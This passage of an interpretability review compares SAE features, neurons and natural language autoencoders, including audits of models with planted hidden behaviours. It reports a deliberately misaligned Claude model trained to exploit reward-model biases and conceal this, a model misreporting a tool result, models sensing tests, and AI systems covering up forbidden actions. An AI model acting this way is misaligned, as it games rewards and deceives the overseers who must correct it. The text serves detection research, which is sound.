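If the model is honest, asking it directly works best. Otherwise, gradient-based scores help by about four or five points and SAE features don't help. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each method measures. The gradient scores were good at distinguishing inputs that affected the decision from those that didn't, while the SAE scores did no better than chance. This fits the earlier finding that activations alone predict a feature's effect poorly. The test may be somewhat unfair to SAEs, though, because it used public Gemma Scope dictionaries,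 which weren't trained on models with the hidden rules.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to see in a model's activations, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes and oddities that arise naturally. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A second agent had to predict, from the original conversation, whether an edit such as renaming the parameters would change the behaviour. It could look up the 15 most active SAE features, with descriptions, at up to 32 tokens at a time. This didn't improve its predictions, and neither did two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language. The result held for two target models and three predictor models.

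The tools usually showed both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. The output of one language-based tool included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The agent had to guess at causes from what was active nearby, the same inference from correlation that misleads people who choose features by their activations.

None of these benchmarks let the agent ablate or amplify individual SAE features. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded interventions, because an agent that could edit the prompt could run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The benchmarks therefore provide strong evidence that giving an agent a list of active features rarely helps, but little evidence about agents that intervene on features. A benchmark could test such agents by letting them intervene on features for one set of prompts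 and then asking them to predict the model's behaviour on another. For comparison, a second agent with the same budget could run black-box experiments.

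## Would the account change if the unit of analysis were not an SAE feature?

In the benchmarks just described, giving an agent a list of active SAE features rarely helped it understand a model, possibly because features are the wrong unit of analysis. The unit limits what a study can report. An experimenter using an SAE can name parts of an activation and say how active each one was, while one studying neurons can say what a single component of the model does in different contexts. A verbaliser is a language model trained to turn an activation into text, so its output can include a plan or a reason that has no entry in the SAE's dictionary.

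### How a modern neuron works

Many recent language models use gated neurons. Each neuron computes two scores from the residual stream $x$ and multiplies them, after passing the gate score through a function called SiLU:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(s) = \frac{s}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$, its activation times its output vector, to the residual stream. If the gate score is 3 and the other score is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the other score is −2, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron adds the opposite vector. If the gate score is −3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of the other score. So a neuron can be strongly active in two opposite ways, called its poles, whereas an SAE feature's activation is never negative.

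### What counts as one job?

Cammarata's informal October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. OpenAI's 2023 study, which Cammarata also worked on, found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

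The new figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as a single job. Cammarata allows a job to have related offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The estimate also counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two clean poles.

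Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one neuron promotes "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. This neuron has one function when judged by its output, though it has two unrelated ones when judged by its inputs. However, a reader who sees only that the neuron is active can't tell which John is meant.

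To read a neuron's output, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a vector added at one layer affects the end of the model, then converts the result into token scores:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, v)$$

Here $v$ is $w_{\text{out}}$, or $-w_{\text{out}}$ if the activation is negative. $J_\ell$ is a matrix of gradients from layer $\ell$ to the end of the model, averaged over many token positions, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. VocabProj is similar but leaves out $J_\ell$, so it doesn't account for how later layers change the vector.

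Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens can give a wrong reading of a vector because some positions contribute noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. Both lenses describe a vector by the tokens it promotes, so they are also poor guides to neurons that mainly direct attention.

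In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define a neuron's job by its place in the network. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output. They cluster these small circuits into groups called modes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for "Tornado". Under this definition, the "John" neuron would have one mode if the same neurons drove it and used its output in both contexts, and two otherwise.

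The three results therefore support one another less than they seem to. A neuron can respond to a single topic and still take part in several circuits, or respond to several topics and always promote the same word.

### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues also tested how much of the model's neuron activity matters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the next-token loss by 2.9%. If the normal loss were 2.0, this increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%.

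Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This makes neurons easier to study, because short descriptions fit these strong activations best. But the test only shows that weak activations matter little on average. It doesn't show that each remaining neuron has a single function, and the average loss could be small even if the damage on a rare kind of text is serious.

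### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. As with SAE features, random text is an easy comparison, and hard negatives would better test whether the description is too broad.

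The simulation test is more demanding than the one OpenAI used in 2023, which measured only the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In this test, a judge predicts the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers measure how much these predictions reduce the loss added by ablating the neuron. The score is this reduction as a share of the largest reduction possible. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 could be recovered, a score of 73% would mean recovering about 0.006. Tigges and colleagues report 73% for strong activations, so the descriptions capture much of the activity that the model uses.

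In the last test, a model wrote new texts from each description, and these texts activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. For this to happen, a description must contain real information about the neuron. But a description that is too narrow could still pass, as it could in SAGE's similar test.

### Larger models need more neurons

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an author writing as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token rose about twentyfold. The same happened in every family of dense models,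 which use all their neurons on every token:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For a person who wants to read everything the model did on a token, the number of unexplained neurons matters more than their share of the total. If 3% of the 286,000 neurons could not be explained, more than 8,000 would be left over on a single token. However, most studies examine one behaviour, and its circuit may be much smaller than the full set of neurons.

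The study also found that the 7.8% kept by Tigges and colleagues doesn't count a shared expert, which is active on every token and wasn't pruned. Including it, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, which is still quite sparse.

The router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert processes only the tokens sent to it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within these groups. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed.

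### Which texts, and which kind of mixing?

Another objection, from *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), concerns the texts, because interpretability should help us anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on random strings of words, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a useful baseline test of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

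Older evidence from image models counts against using neurons as the unit of analysis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained AlexNet less completely than principal components did, and were harder for people to understand. This result may not apply to newer networks. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another early image model, were easy to interpret, but that the share rose to 99–100% after ordinary improvements to the architecture.

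Cammarata also argues that researchers were wrong to explain polysemantic neurons by superposition. But readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition, which is distinct from polysemanticity, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all of which write to a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions. Their output vectors must overlap even if each neuron has only one function, so editing one neuron can still interfere with the outputs of others.

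### The missing comparison with SAE features

Most of these results concern neurons alone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with SAEs in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. They used gradients to trace neuron circuits, including one for subject–verb agreement and one for naming the capital of the state a city is in. An experimenter who uses an SAE only to get a short list of causes may therefore not need one. The result doesn't show that the neurons on the list are as easy to describe as SAE features.

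*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with trained tools in practical tasks. An AI agent or a similarity search picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but they steered models about as well as trained methods. This is a good result for a method that needs no training, especially since SAE features often steer poorly unless the experimenter selects them by their effect on the output.

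We can't directly compare the published counts for neurons and SAE features. The largest Gemma 3 model's 286,000 neurons average about 4,600 per layer across its 62 layers, while most published SAEs have an L0 below 400. But an SAE leaves an error term, and the neuron figure reflects pruning every layer at once. An SAE trained on the residual stream also describes the combined output of all earlier layers, whereas a layer's neurons describe only what that layer adds.

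To compare neurons and features fairly, an experimenter would train several SAEs on the MLP outputs of one model, using different seeds and widths, and measure how many neurons and how many features it takes to keep the loss within the same limit. The same agent would then describe a random sample of each, with the same budget, and the experimenter would test the descriptions on the same paraphrases and hard negatives. Ablations of matched strength would show whether one type of unit has more specific effects. Random directions should also go through the whole procedure, in case a capable agent can find a plausible description for almost anything.

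Neurons have a clear advantage over SAE features because two teams studying the same model start with the same neurons. They don't have to train a dictionary, so they avoid the instability between SAE seeds and widths. But the experimenter still has to decide how strong an activation must be to count, whether to separate the poles, and how similar two circuits must be to belong to one mode. A different choice could change the number of modes found for the same neuron from one to three.

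### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has an encoder and a decoder, like an SAE, but both are language models and the code between them is a passage of fewer than 500 tokens. The encoder, called the activation verbaliser (AV), receives a single activation and writes the passage. The decoder, called the activation reconstructor (AR), reads only the passage and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

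$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h))\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer.

As with an SAE, this loss doesn't require the code to be true or even readable. Both models start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers first train them on summaries of the text that produced each activation. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled passages even as reconstruction improved. A penalty on drifting too far also helps keep the text readable. The trained NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in activations.

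### How can anyone check the sentences?

The two models might develop a private code, so that the reconstructor doesn't rely on the passage's plain meaning. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased passages, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, which is evidence against such a code.

Some of an NLA's claims are easy to check because they concern the text the model was reading. Many of these were false, and the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred on several tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting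 a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

Claims about a model's plans need an intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and the NLA's text at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They then reconstructed activations from both versions and steered with the difference:

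$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \text{AR}(\text{edited text}) - \text{AR}(\text{original text})$$

At a high enough steering strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences. It might also have simply promoted the word "mouse", which was in the edited text.

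In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a reward function that favoured even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed the NLA's text to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the difference at one token. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. Because the edit didn't name the new answer, this is better evidence that the text described something the model was using.

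The researchers also checked the NLA's claims that the model suspected a test. They flagged a transcript if the NLA's text mentioned an evaluation at any of 50 randomly chosen tokens. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The flagging rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it was being tested. The rate also rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from suspecting a test. These results support using the rate to compare conditions, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

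### What readable text costs

SAE features mean nothing to a reader until someone interprets them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary, gives this as a reason for wanting text instead. But an experimenter who switches to text gives up several things.

A dictionary has a fixed list of features, so an experimenter can count how often feature 1085 is active and ablate it on every prompt. An NLA has no such list and can describe the same activation differently each time it runs, so someone has to judge whether two passages make the same claim. A claim also has no direction of its own, so to intervene on it, the experimenter has to edit the text and assume the reconstructor changes only what was edited.

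The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can guess. If an activation suggests a Korean dynasty, the verbaliser can name a plausible king even if the activation doesn't encode one. An SAE feature can have a misleading label too, but others can measure the feature's activation and use it to correct the label.

Because of these differences, the two units are useful at different stages of a study. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. The text also mentioned deception, but only at the misreported answer, so the researchers don't think the model had planned to deceive. They then traced SAE features with gradients and found that one for "ends in 91", from the earlier calculation, outweighed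 one for "ends in 92", from the tool. This confirmed how the model reached its answer, but a feature for a number's last digits can't show whether the model recognised the discrepancy.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on the long-term goal of understanding networks completely by breaking them into parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

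Lindsey argues that recent models and incidents make tools that inspect activations more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so reading a model's words may reveal less about what it is doing. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were representing when they acted. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

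These needs favour units that can express a motive or a belief, even imprecisely, but those units may not be the ones that describe the model's computation best. An investigator who has to explain an incident within days may reasonably start with a verbaliser, but in a public report, a false sentence about a model's motive could do more harm than a vague feature label.

### One behaviour in two units

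Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared features and sentences on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. The model had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this.

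An agent had to investigate this model and find the root cause of its behaviour. Suppose it asks for a recipe and the model adds chocolate. These are the accounts it could give, with a possible test of each:

| | SAE features | NLA text |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | A feature for chocolate in recipes | A statement that this is a known reward-model bias |
| What it would report | The model has a tendency to add chocolate to recipes | The model adds chocolate because it has learned that reward models favour it |
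| What else this predicts | More chocolate in other recipes | Other behaviours from the same list, such as not recommending doctors |
| A test that could refute it | Ablate the feature and see whether the model adds chocolate as often | Edit the mention of reward models and see whether the biases persist |

Both reports could be true. The SAE report describes one habit, while the NLA report connects many habits and explains them. In the experiment, agents with an NLA sometimes found the root cause without access to the training data, while adding an SAE didn't reliably help. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases agents found, so its main benefit was connecting a bias to the general explanation.

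The grading favoured that level of description. A report passed only if it showed that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon, so an accurate report about chocolate alone would have failed. Grading by another rule, such as the number of biases found, would have shown little difference.

The tools differed in their exposure to the invented study as well as in their unit of analysis. Both were trained on general text that didn't include the study, but the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on documents about it. The NLA's sentences may therefore draw on what the copy learned from those documents as well as on what the activation contains. One could test this by training another NLA that starts from the original Haiku 3.5 and applying it to the same activations. The SAE had no such advantage, and in earlier work agents did succeed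 with an SAE trained on data that included the documents.

The layer also mattered. The NLA in the main comparison read activations from just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an experimenter who used only that layer would have reported much the same thing from the NLA's sentences as from SAE features.
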